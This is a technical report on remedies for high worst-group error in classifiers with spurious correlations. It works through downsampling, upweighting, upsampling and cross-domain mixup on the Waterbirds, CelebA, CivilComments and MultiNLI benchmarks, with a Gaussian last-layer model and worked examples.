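# Downsampling, upweighting and mixup as remedies for high worst-group error

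## Groups, worst-group error and the three remedies

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or comments, into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually train it to minimise its average error on labelled examples and judge it by its average error on new ones. That average can be low even when the model fails completely on a small part of the data. For example, CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to test hair-colour classifiers, has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would have an average error of 0.85 percent.

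Trained models also behave like this, though less neatly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image network that classified 97.3 percent of bird photographs correctly on average but 60.0 percent in its worst group. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training still fails on text when the link between a document's source and its label changes after training. Downsampling, upweighting and mixup are three common remedies that change the training examples, or how much each one counts, rather than the network itself.

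Every example has a class y, which the model should predict, and a domain d, an attribute such as the background of a photograph or the gender of the person in it. The domain, also called the spurious attribute, is correlated with the class in the training data but should not determine the prediction. A group consists of all examples that share a class and a domain. Minority groups have few training examples, usually because they reverse the normal pairing of class and domain, as with waterbirds in a forest. The association between domain and class is a spurious correlation, which helps prediction on the training data as a whole but misleads the model in the minority groups. Core features, such as the bird's appearance, help predict the class in every group.

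Nothing in the training data indicates that the background is the wrong cue. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, the rule "waterbird if the background is water, otherwise landbird" is right on 95 percent of the training images but wrong on every image in the two minority groups.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

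R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ measures how badly the model's output on input xᵢ fits the label yᵢ. Worst-group error (WGE) is the highest error rate over all groups:

WGE(f) = max over (y, d) of E(y, d), where E(y, d) = P(predicted class ≠ y | class y, domain d)

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is one minus WGE. The average error is a weighted mean of the same group errors, Σ π(y, d) E(y, d), where π(y, d) is the group's share of the data. A model's average error on any later mixture of these groups therefore cannot exceed its WGE. A low average error, however, guarantees little about WGE, because a group with share π adds at most π to the average. On data with the proportions of Waterbirds, where the smallest group has a share of 1.2 percent, an average error of 1 percent guarantees only that WGE is no higher than 86 percent.

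### The four benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for their 2019 paper by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto scenes of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests or broadleaf forests. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the domain is the background. In the training set, 95 percent of each class appears against the matching background, but in the validation and test sets each class is split evenly between land and water. Researchers therefore usually weight the test groups by their training shares when they report average accuracy.

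Published papers give two versions of the group counts. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land, and the table in LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, matches this. The other version swaps both the birds and the backgrounds, so the error is hard to spot because 95 percent of each class still appears on its matching background. The error matters because it makes landbirds, the larger class, appear to be the smaller one.

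In CelebA the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the domain is gender. About 24 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men in the training set are blond.

CivilComments consists of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its domain is the mention of one of eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion). A coarse version of the dataset records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which gives four groups when combined with the two classes. Another version pairs each identity with each class, which gives 16 groups. A comment that mentions two identities then belongs to two groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

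MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The domain is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Of the pairs with such a word, 76 percent are contradictions, an artifact of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. A model can use these words as a shortcut to predict contradiction, but only 7 percent of all pairs contain one.

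The counts below follow LaBonte and colleagues, with CivilComments in its coarse version.

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
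| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 74,780 |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 43,778 |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 6,455 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 8,769 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
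| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 886 |
| | neither, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
| | neither, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |

The four datasets differ more than their shared use suggests. Waterbirds has a small group in each class, while CelebA has only one very small group, in the smaller class. The smallest group in CivilComments has more than twice as many examples as the whole Waterbirds training set, so it is small mainly relative to the rest of its dataset. The group sizes in the test column also matter, because WGE on CelebA is usually measured on just 180 portraits of blond men. If a model's true error on that group is 20 percent, sampling variation alone gives the measured error a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

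### The remedies and their names

Downsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. If there are G groups and the smallest has m examples, G × m examples remain. The model trains on them with the ordinary average loss. Researchers usually draw the subset once, before training starts.

Upweighting keeps all the examples and multiplies the loss on each by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) gives the usual choice:

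c(y, d) = 1 / (G × π(y, d))

A group that makes up 1/G of the data gets a factor of 1, a rarer group gets a larger factor, and a more common group gets a smaller one, so every group has the same total weight.

Upsampling reaches the same balance by changing how often each example is drawn. The algorithm picks a group uniformly at random, then picks a random example from that group. Each draw selects a given example in a group of size k with probability 1/(G × k), compared with 1/n under ordinary sampling. The ratio of these probabilities, n/(G × k), is the upweighting factor, so upsampling and upweighting agree in expectation. They still differ in practice, because upweighting draws examples from small groups less often than upsampling does but gives each one a larger effect on the model's update.

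Mixup trains on blends. From two examples it makes a new one,

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

with the labels written as vectors that have a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution: with α = 1 every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and as α shrinks towards 0 the blends turn back into the original examples. Standard mixup pairs examples at random, whatever their groups. Cross-domain mixup pairs only examples of the same class from different domains. Blending a waterbird on a lake with a waterbird in a forest gives a picture with a bit of both backgrounds, and its label is still simply "waterbird".

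As LaBonte and colleagues point out, the names of these methods are used inconsistently. "Reweighting" is the worst case. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use it in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* to mean changing the loss, while Idrissi and colleagues use it to mean changing the sampling probabilities. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) refer to upweighting but implement it by sampling each group equally often. Cross-domain mixup also goes by other names, including "intra-class domain mixup" in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* by Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) and "group interpolation" in *Just Mix Once* (2022).

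| Method | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | which examples remain | subsampling, undersampling; subsetting (LaBonte and colleagues); SUBG and SUBY (Idrissi and colleagues) |
| Upweighting | the loss on each example | importance weighting; reweighting (Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) |
| Upsampling | how often each example comes up | reweighting, RWG and RWY (Idrissi and colleagues); upweighting (Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) |
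| Cross-domain mixup | the examples themselves | intra-class domain mixup (Welfert and colleagues); group interpolation (*Just Mix Once*) |

The last letter in SUBG, SUBY, RWG and RWY shows what the method balances. G stands for group balancing, which equalizes the shares of all groups and so needs a domain label for every training example. Y stands for class balancing, which equalizes only the classes and so saves people the work of labelling domains. But class balancing doesn't change the mix of domains within each class. About 5 percent of the waterbirds in Waterbirds still stand on land afterward. In MultiNLI, the three classes are almost the same size to begin with, so class balancing has almost no effect. Group balancing removes the correlation between class and domain, so the background of a Waterbirds training image no longer carries any information about the type of bird.

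### Last-layer retraining and group DRO

Researchers can apply these remedies while training a whole network or only at its final step. A typical network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and a last linear layer turns the features into a prediction, f(x) = wᵀφ(x) + b. Last-layer retraining freezes φ and fits w and b afresh. In the version of Kirichenko and colleagues, Deep Feature Reweighting, the network first trains by ERM on all the data; a new last layer then trains on a small held-out set that they have downsampled to equal groups. (That is yet another use of "reweighting", this time of features.)

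This method depends on the frozen features containing what the new layer needs. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 by putting the test birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy of an ERM-trained network rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent without any retraining. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. However, reweighting features cannot recover a core feature that the network never learned. The method remains in use, and Tan and colleagues include it among the nineteen algorithms in their 2026 toolkit. Welfert and colleagues chose it to compare the three remedies because a linear layer on fixed features is simple enough to analyse exactly.

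Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is the usual baseline for all three remedies. It minimizes the largest average loss of any group by shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest current loss. It needs the same group labels as group-balanced upweighting, but weights groups by how hard they are to fit rather than by their size.

### Where the remedies come from

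Resampling and loss weighting predate the concern with groups. They come from research on class imbalance, where a whole class is rare, such as fraudulent payments among legitimate ones. Tan and colleagues credit upsampling and downsampling to work by Nathalie Japkowicz in 2000. Upweighting also has roots in importance weighting in statistics, for which Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira on training and test data with different distributions. Sagawa and colleagues report that research on class imbalance had concluded by 2018 that reweighting typically does at least as well as subsampling, but this ranking has not fully held for groups.

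In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed the method for a different purpose. They wanted to improve average accuracy and make networks less prone to memorizing wrong labels, by encouraging them to behave linearly between training examples. They also reported that blending only inputs with the same label did not bring those gains. Cross-domain mixup blends only same-label inputs, so any help it gives to small groups presumably comes from the pairing of domains. An experiment on bird images in *Just Mix Once* is consistent with this. Standard mixup did not improve worst-group accuracy, while blending majority with minority examples of the same class did much better.

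No remedy has replaced the others. Tan and colleagues found in 2026 that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data was still a strong baseline against newer algorithms. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a weighted loss on Waterbirds, because downsampling would leave too few images to train on, and downsampling on CelebA, because the weights would grow large enough to destabilize training.

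## What each remedy does to the Waterbirds training set

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the same group counts as LaBonte and colleagues. The set is small enough to work out each remedy's effect by hand, and the calculations below are this report's own, based on these counts.

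The table shows how much each group contributes to training. For mixup, an image that makes up 70 percent of a blend counts as 0.7 of an image. A pass covers 224 images under downsampling and 4,795 images, draws or pairs otherwise.

| Training procedure | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Appearances of each waterbird on land per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
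| Ordinary training | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 1 |
| Downsampling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Upweighting | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1, with its loss multiplied by 21.4 |
| Upsampling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | about 21 |
| Random-pair mixup | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | about 2, at half weight on average |
| Cross-domain mixup | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% | about 20, at half weight on average |

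### Discarding, weighting and repeating

Downsampling keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and 56 randomly chosen images from each of the other three groups, 224 in all, or 4.7 percent of the training set. It keeps about 30 percent of the landbirds on water, 5.3 percent of the waterbirds on water, and 1.6 percent of the landbirds on land. Two independently downsampled sets would share, on average, fewer than one image of a landbird on land, so two training runs can use almost entirely different examples of the largest group.

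Under upweighting, an image in a group of size n_g gets the factor n/(4n_g), with n = 4,795:

- 21.4 for waterbirds on land
- 6.5 for landbirds on water
- 1.13 for waterbirds on water
- 0.34 for landbirds on land

Upweighting gives each group a total weight of about 1,199, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Each group's share is the same as under downsampling, and Welfert and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same expected loss.

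Under upsampling, each draw selects a particular waterbird on land with probability 1/224, so that image appears about 21 times in a pass of 4,795 draws. A particular landbird on land appears 0.34 times on average and has a 71 percent chance of being missing from a given pass. The set of missing landbirds changes with each pass, whereas downsampling leaves out the same images in every pass unless someone draws a new subset.

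Upsampling and upweighting give the optimizer quite different batches. Sagawa and colleagues trained their image networks on mini-batches of 128. A batch of that size from the original data contains no waterbird on land about 22 percent of the time, and upweighting has no effect on a group that is absent. When a batch contains exactly one, upweighting typically gives that image about 18 percent of the batch's total weight. Upsampling puts around 32 waterbirds on land in each batch, and many of these images repeat within a few updates.

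### Effective sample size

Upweighting trains on 21 times as many images as downsampling, but provides less than 21 times as much information. A better comparison uses the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average the same variance as the weighted data.

Take any quantity that one can measure on each image, such as the loss of a fixed model. Suppose that it varies independently from image to image with the same variance σ² inside every group. The upweighted average is just the mean of the four group means:

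(1/4) Σ_g z̄_g

The mean of a group of n_g images has variance σ²/n_g, so the variance of the whole is:

(σ²/16) Σ_g 1/n_g

An average of n_eff equally weighted images would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives:

n_eff = 16 / Σ_g (1/n_g) = 16 / (1/3,498 + 1/184 + 1/56 + 1/1,057) ≈ 652

By this measure the 4,795 weighted images are worth about 652 equally weighted ones, which is 2.9 times the 224 images that downsampling keeps.

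Upweighting always has less than four times the effective data of downsampling, however large the majority groups are. The sum of the reciprocals of the four group sizes is larger than the reciprocal of the smallest, 1/n_min, so the effective sample size under upweighting is below 16 × n_min, which is 896 for Waterbirds. Downsampling keeps 4 × n_min images. With G groups, the same argument gives a limit of G.

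The 56 waterbirds on land account for 73 percent of the variance, and the 3,498 landbirds on land for about 1 percent. Adding unlimited landbirds on land would raise the effective sample size only from 652 to 660. Adding one waterbird on land would raise it to 661, and adding 56 would raise it to 1,026.

The factor of four assumes equal variances, which is doubtful here because a model that relies on the background will probably have more variable losses in the groups where the background misleads it. If the variance in the two minority groups is four times that in the majority groups, the advantage of upweighting falls from 2.9 to 1.9. The effective sample size also describes only the average over all groups. Both methods still have 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the advantage of upweighting comes entirely from the other three groups.

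The bound also helps interpret a result of Welfert and colleagues, who give rates at which a last layer fitted to finite data approaches the ideal one under squared-error loss. With p features, the squared distance shrinks like p/n for upweighting and like p/n_min for downsampling. The ratio of these rates is about 86 for the Waterbirds counts, which does not establish an 86-fold advantage for upweighting. The rates leave out constant factors, and the constant for upweighting depends on how rare the smallest group is. If the group shares stay fixed as the dataset grows, n_min is a fixed fraction of n and the two rates are the same. In simulations by Welfert and colleagues, all the methods converged at similar rates, and they suggest that a tighter analysis may be possible.

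### Which images mixup pairs

Standard mixup picks both images at random, so it leaves the imbalance where it was. In a pass of 4,795 pairs, each waterbird on land appears about twice, once as the first image and once, on average, as somebody else's partner. The share of pairs with at least one waterbird on land is:

1 − (1 − 56/4,795)² ≈ 2.3%

When mixup pairs training examples at random, 53 percent of pairs consist of two landbirds on land. A waterbird on land is paired with a landbird on land 73 percent of the time. The blended example then has only land in its background and a label that is part waterbird, part landbird.

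Mixup with random pairs doesn't weaken the correlation between bird type and background, which is 0.87 in the original images. Blending reduces the variance of bird type, the variance of background and their covariance by the same factor, so the correlation doesn't change.

Cross-domain mixup pairs each image with one of the same class from the other domain. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, point out that such a rule changes the training distribution even before any images are mixed. The new distribution is the average of the distributions of the first images and their partners. Among the first images, 22.0 percent are waterbirds on water and 1.2 percent are waterbirds on land. These figures are reversed among the partners, because each waterbird on water is paired with one on land and vice versa, so the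 average is 11.6 percent for each group. Landbirds on land and on water, at 73.0 and 3.8 percent of the first images, likewise average 38.4 percent each.

Each class is now evenly split between land and water, so the background no longer predicts the class. Waterbirds still make up 23 percent of the total and landbirds 77 percent, because each image is mixed only with images of its own class. Waterbirds on land therefore contribute less than half as much as under group balancing.

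A pass contains 1,113 waterbird pairs, each with exactly one of the 56 images of waterbirds on land. Each of those 56 images therefore appears about 20 times, nearly as often as under upsampling. Upsampling repeats the same picture, while cross-domain mixup blends it with about 20 different images of waterbirds on water. The 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water allow 59,192 different pairs, but these still contain only 56 examples of a waterbird in front of a forest.

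Yao and colleagues describe cross-domain mixup in two ways that give the groups different shares. Their printed algorithm draws a batch from the whole training set and then finds partners, which produces the 11.6 and 38.4 percent above. Their appendix, however, describes drawing one batch from each group in every iteration. This also balances the classes and gives every group 25 percent, so a comparison with ordinary training includes the effect of class balancing.

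Their method also pairs images of different classes that share a background. On Waterbirds, they choose between the two kinds of pairing at random with equal probability. If every image is paired with one of the other class on the same background, each land group makes up 37.1 percent of the mixed data and each water group 12.9 percent. This also removes the correlation between class and background, but it balances only the classes, not the backgrounds. Each waterbird on land appears about 63 times per pass, because all 3,498 landbirds on land are paired with images from a group of 56.

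### Points between the groups

Downsampling, upweighting and upsampling change only how much each group counts. If P_g is the distribution of images in group g, ordinary training uses the mixture Σ π_g P_g, and the three methods replace each share π_g with 1/4. Mixup creates images that no choice of shares can produce, such as a picture that is half lake and half forest. Each blend lies on the straight line between two training images, at a point set by the mixing weight λ.

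In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) prove that mixup of random pairs is equivalent to a two-step change. Every image and label first moves part of the way towards the training set's average image and label, then receives random noise that averages to zero. If the mixing weight λ is uniform between 0 and 1, they move a quarter of the way. On Waterbirds the average label is 23 percent waterbird, so a waterbird's label drops from 100 to about 81 percent waterbird, while a landbird's label drops only to about 94 percent landbird. The average image is 74 percent land background, so the majority largely determines both the average image and the average label towards which all examples move.

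Cross-domain mixup blends pairs of images that show the same kind of bird, waterbird or landbird, on different backgrounds. This moves the images mainly along the direction in which the backgrounds differ, so it shrinks the average difference between backgrounds without shrinking the average difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

The blended label is right only if whatever lies between two waterbirds is also a waterbird, which need not be true. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) includes an example with three equally common inputs, −1, 0 and 1, whose labels are 1, 0 and 1. The curve y = x² fits them perfectly. But mixup blends −1 with 1, which puts points with the label 1 all along the line between them, including right next to the real example with the label 0. With uniform λ, the curve is lower than the blended labels by 2/9 on average over all pairs,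 so training on the blends leads to a different model. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives another case in which mixup fails to minimize the ordinary training loss, but proves that it does minimize it under mild conditions.

In last-layer retraining the danger is smaller, because the blending can take place in the network's features and the layer on top is linear. The score of a blend is then the same blend of the two original scores:

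f(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

If the layer classifies two waterbirds correctly, it also classifies every blend of them correctly. For the same reason, blending can hide a mistake. For example, if positive scores mean waterbird, and the layer gives a waterbird on land a score of −1 and its partner on water a score of 3, then with uniform λ three quarters of their blends have a positive score. The layer therefore classifies most of the blends correctly even though it misclassifies the bird on land. Upsampling would always present that bird unblended.

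### The mixing weight

The Beta(α, α) distribution of the mixing weight λ is symmetric around 1/2 for every α. Both images in a pair therefore contribute half on average, and the shares in the table do not depend on α. What α controls is how far the blends lie from the original images, through the variance of λ:

Var(λ) = 1 / (4(2α + 1))

With α = 0.2, the image with the smaller weight contributes about 10 percent of a blend on average. It contributes 25 percent with α = 1 and 31 percent with α = 2, the value Yao and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that values between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, while large values made their networks underfit. They tuned α for average accuracy with random pairs, so their range may not suit cross-domain pairs, where α determines how much the background still varies.

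If we record the background as 0 for land and 1 for water, its variance within each class is 1/4 in a group-balanced set. In cross-domain blends, the variance equals that of the mixing weight λ, which is 1/12 for α = 1. As α grows without limit, every blend becomes an even mixture of land and water. The background then carries no information, but the model also never trains on an ordinary picture of a bird against a single background.

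As α approaches 0, mixup stops blending images and returns one image from each pair, either with equal probability. With random pairs, this is ordinary training, as Zhang and colleagues note. Cross-domain pairs instead resample the data so that each waterbird group makes up 11.6 percent and each landbird group 38.4 percent. The effective sample size is then about 912, compared with 652 under full group balancing, because this resampling relies less heavily on the 56 waterbirds on land.

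Teney and colleagues use this limit to separate the two effects of cross-domain mixup in an experiment. They select pairs as usual, then train on the unmixed images. In the theoretical model that Welfert and colleagues analyse, where both classes are equally common, the solution for cross-domain mixup converges to the one for downsampling and upweighting as α approaches 0.

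## A Gaussian model in which all three remedies tie

WGE depends on the groups' shares, where they lie in feature space and how much they overlap. Welfert and colleagues model each group's frozen features as a Gaussian, which gives closed formulas for the best last layer under each remedy and for its WGE. Their model follows an analysis by Yao and colleagues, who proved that their selective mixup has a lower WGE than ordinary training or random-pair mixup when the spurious correlation is strong. Welfert and colleagues derive exact values rather than an inequality, and add downsampling and upweighting to the comparison.

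### Why the weights cancel

Downsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation for any distribution of features, Gaussian or not. Take any model f and any loss ℓ, and write L(y, d) for the expected loss on the group with class y and domain d. Upweighting multiplies the loss in each group by 1/(4π(y, d)), so its expected loss is:

Σ π(y, d) × [1 / (4π(y, d))] × L(y, d) = ¼ Σ L(y, d)

Downsampling gives each group a share of ¼, so its expected loss is also ¼ Σ L(y, d). The two methods minimize the same function of f, so they have the same minimizers. With G groups, 1/G replaces ¼. A penalty on the size of the weights adds the same term to both losses, so the result also holds for Deep Feature Reweighting, which downsamples and penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values.

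This proof uses expected losses, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. On a finite dataset, the two methods average over different examples and fit different layers. The proof also doesn't extend to mixup, because mixup changes the distribution of features within each group as well as the group shares.

### The assumptions

The model has two classes and two domains. In terms of Waterbirds, let class 1 be waterbirds, class 0 landbirds, domain S land and domain T water. Welfert and colleagues make four assumptions:

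1. The features of each group follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ(y, d) and a covariance matrix Σ that all four groups share.
2. The classes are equally common. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each have share π₀, which is at most ¼, and the other two groups each have share ½ − π₀.
3. The class shift, Δ_D = μ(1, d) − μ(0, d), is the same on both backgrounds. It follows that the domain shift, Δ_C = μ(y, S) − μ(y, T), is the same for both kinds of bird, and the four means form a parallelogram.
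4. The two shifts are orthogonal relative to the noise: Δ_CᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_D = 0.

The subscripts are easy to misread because each one marks what stays fixed. Δ_D is the difference between classes within a domain, and Δ_C is the difference between domains within a class.

The norm ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) measures the length of a shift in units of within-group noise, so ‖Δ_D‖ = 3 means that the class means are three standard deviations apart. Orthogonality in the fourth assumption means that the two shifts are at right angles after the features are rescaled to make the noise equal in every direction. In the simulations of Welfert and colleagues, the shifts lie along lines 45 degrees apart in the raw features but are orthogonal after this rescaling.

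### The optimal last layers

The last layer minimizes the squared error between its score wᵀx + b and the label (0 or 1), and predicts "waterbird" when the score is above ½. The w that minimizes this loss is Var(X)⁻¹Cov(X, Y), so a remedy can affect the solution only through the means and covariances of the features it trains on. The Gaussian assumption matters only for computing error rates from the solution.

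In group-balanced data, background and class are two independent coin flips, each with variance ¼. The solution for downsampling and upweighting is therefore:

w = ¼ (Σ + ¼Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ + ¼Δ_DΔ_Dᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_D

Cross-domain mixup averages two independent examples, which reduces the noise, and replaces the coin flip for the background with the mixing weight λ:

w = ¼ (2E[λ²]Σ + Var(λ)Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ + ¼Δ_DΔ_Dᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_D

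In the original data most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds on land, so the average difference between the classes mixes the two shifts. Call it Δ̄ = Δ_D − (1 − 4π₀)Δ_C. The ERM solution is:

w = ¼ (Σ + 2π₀(1 − 2π₀)Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ + ¼Δ̄Δ̄ᵀ)⁻¹ Δ̄

In all three cases the intercept b puts the boundary through the centre of the parallelogram, so the errors depend only on the direction of w. That direction always has the form

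Σ⁻¹(Δ_D − cΔ_C)

for some number c. When c is positive, a land background lowers the waterbird score. Under orthogonality all three remedies have c = 0, which makes the score independent of the background. Every group then has the same error, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

WGE = Φ(−‖Δ_D‖ / 2)

ERM has

c = (1 − 4π₀) / (1 + 2π₀(1 − 2π₀)‖Δ_C‖²)

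and its worst groups are the two minority groups, with error

WGE = Φ( (c‖Δ_C‖² − ‖Δ_D‖²) / (2√(‖Δ_D‖² + c²‖Δ_C‖²)) )

This expression rises with c, and c falls from 1 to 0 as π₀ rises from 0 to ¼. ERM is therefore strictly worse than the three remedies whenever π₀ is below ¼, and matches them when the groups are balanced. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, which has several of the same authors, compares ERM with downsampling and upweighting for non-Gaussian groups too, as long as the features are distributed symmetrically around the group mean in every direction.

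### A worked example

Suppose that ‖Δ_D‖ = 3, ‖Δ_C‖ = 4 and π₀ = 1/64, so the minority groups together make up about 3 percent of the data. After rescaling the noise to 1, the group means can be placed at these points, with the class on the first axis and the background on the second:

| Group | Mean | Share | ERM error | Error with any of the three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | (1.5, −2) | 48.4% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
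| Waterbird, land | (1.5, 2) | 1.6% | 55.6% | 6.7% |
| Landbird, land | (−1.5, 2) | 48.4% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Landbird, water | (−1.5, −2) | 1.6% | 55.6% | 6.7% |

For ERM, c is 12/19, or about 0.63, so w points along (3, −2.53). The average waterbird on land scores 1.5 × 3 − 2 × 2.53 = −0.55 relative to the boundary, so ERM misclassifies it and more than half of its group. With any of the three remedies, w points along (3, 0) and every group mean is 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary, so each group's error rate is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7 percent.

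The remedies raise the average error on data with the original proportions from 2.5 to 6.7 percent, because the background helps to predict the class in that data and the balanced layers do not use it.

ERM's WGE falls quickly as the minority groups grow, to 15 percent when each has a 10 percent share. It rises when the background is easier to detect, to 81 percent with ‖Δ_C‖ = 6 and π₀ back at 1/64. Neither change affects the three remedies, whose error depends only on the class shift.

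### When the two shifts are not orthogonal

A trained network need not encode class and background at right angles. For example, a feature that responds to tall, thin shapes might be active for both the legs of wading birds and the trunks of a bamboo forest. Waterbirds and land backgrounds would then both increase that feature's activation, and r = Δ_CᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_D would be positive.

Welfert and colleagues derive the weights for all the methods without using orthogonality, but they need it to prove that mixup ties with downsampling and upweighting. The example below is this report's own and applies their formulas to a case without orthogonality.

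Dividing the matrix in the mixup solution by 2E[λ²] puts it in the same form as the one for downsampling. Ignoring the Δ_D term, which affects only the length of w, each remedy inverts a matrix Σ + vΔ_CΔ_Cᵀ. The number v is the variance of the background relative to the noise, and it controls how strongly the layer suppresses the domain direction. For downsampling and upweighting v is ¼. For mixup with λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution it is:

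v = Var(λ) / (2E[λ²]) = 1 / (4(α + 1))

This is below ¼ for every positive α. With α = 2, blending cuts the noise variance by 40 percent but the background variance by 80 percent, which gives v = 1/12. The layer therefore trains on data whose background varies less, relative to the noise, than it does in real images.

The general formula for c under the remedies is:

c = vr / (1 + v‖Δ_C‖²)

If r is zero, c is zero whatever the value of v, which is why the methods tie under orthogonality. Otherwise c depends on v, and the two kinds of group have different errors:

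- waterbirds on land and landbirds on water: Φ( −[‖Δ_D‖² + (1 − c)r − c‖Δ_C‖²] / (2‖Δ_D − cΔ_C‖) )
- waterbirds on water and landbirds on land: Φ( −[‖Δ_D‖² − (1 + c)r + c‖Δ_C‖²] / (2‖Δ_D − cΔ_C‖) )

We keep ‖Δ_D‖ = 3, ‖Δ_C‖ = 4 and π₀ = 1/64 but set r = 6, which makes the angle between the shifts 60 degrees.

| Last layer | v | c | Error, training minority groups | Error, training majority groups | WGE |
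|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 0.754 | 60.4% | 4.0% | 60.4% |
| Downsampling, upweighting | 1/4 | 0.300 | 5.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 1/8 | 0.250 | 3.6% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Mixup, α = 2 | 1/12 | 0.214 | 2.7% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Best linear classifier | – | 0.375 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

All three remedies still improve greatly on ERM, but they no longer tie, and their worst groups are now the majority groups. If r were −6, the remedies would have the same WGE, but their worst groups would be the minority groups.

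Coordinates give an independent check of the table. With the noise rescaled to 1, let Δ_C be (0, 4) and Δ_D be (2.598, 1.5), which have the required lengths and an inner product of 6. The mean of the waterbirds on water is half of Δ_D − Δ_C, or (1.299, −1.25). The downsampled layer points along Δ_D − 0.3Δ_C = (2.598, 0.3), which has length 2.615. The mean is therefore 1.147 standard deviations from the boundary, since (2.598 × 1.299 − 0.3 × 1.25) / 2.615 = 1.147. This gives an error rate of Φ(−1.147), or 12.6 percent, which matches the table.

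The best linear classifier gives no weight to the second coordinate, along which the background varies, which requires c = r/‖Δ_C‖² = 0.375. No other direction can do better. The smaller of the two waterbird groups' distances from the boundary cannot exceed any weighted average of the two. With weights of 0.3125 for the group on land and 0.6875 for the group on water, this average is at most ½‖Δ_D − 0.375Δ_C‖ = 1.299 for any w, and the layer with c = 0.375 reaches this limit in both groups. Moving the boundary away from the centre would only help one class at the expense of the other.

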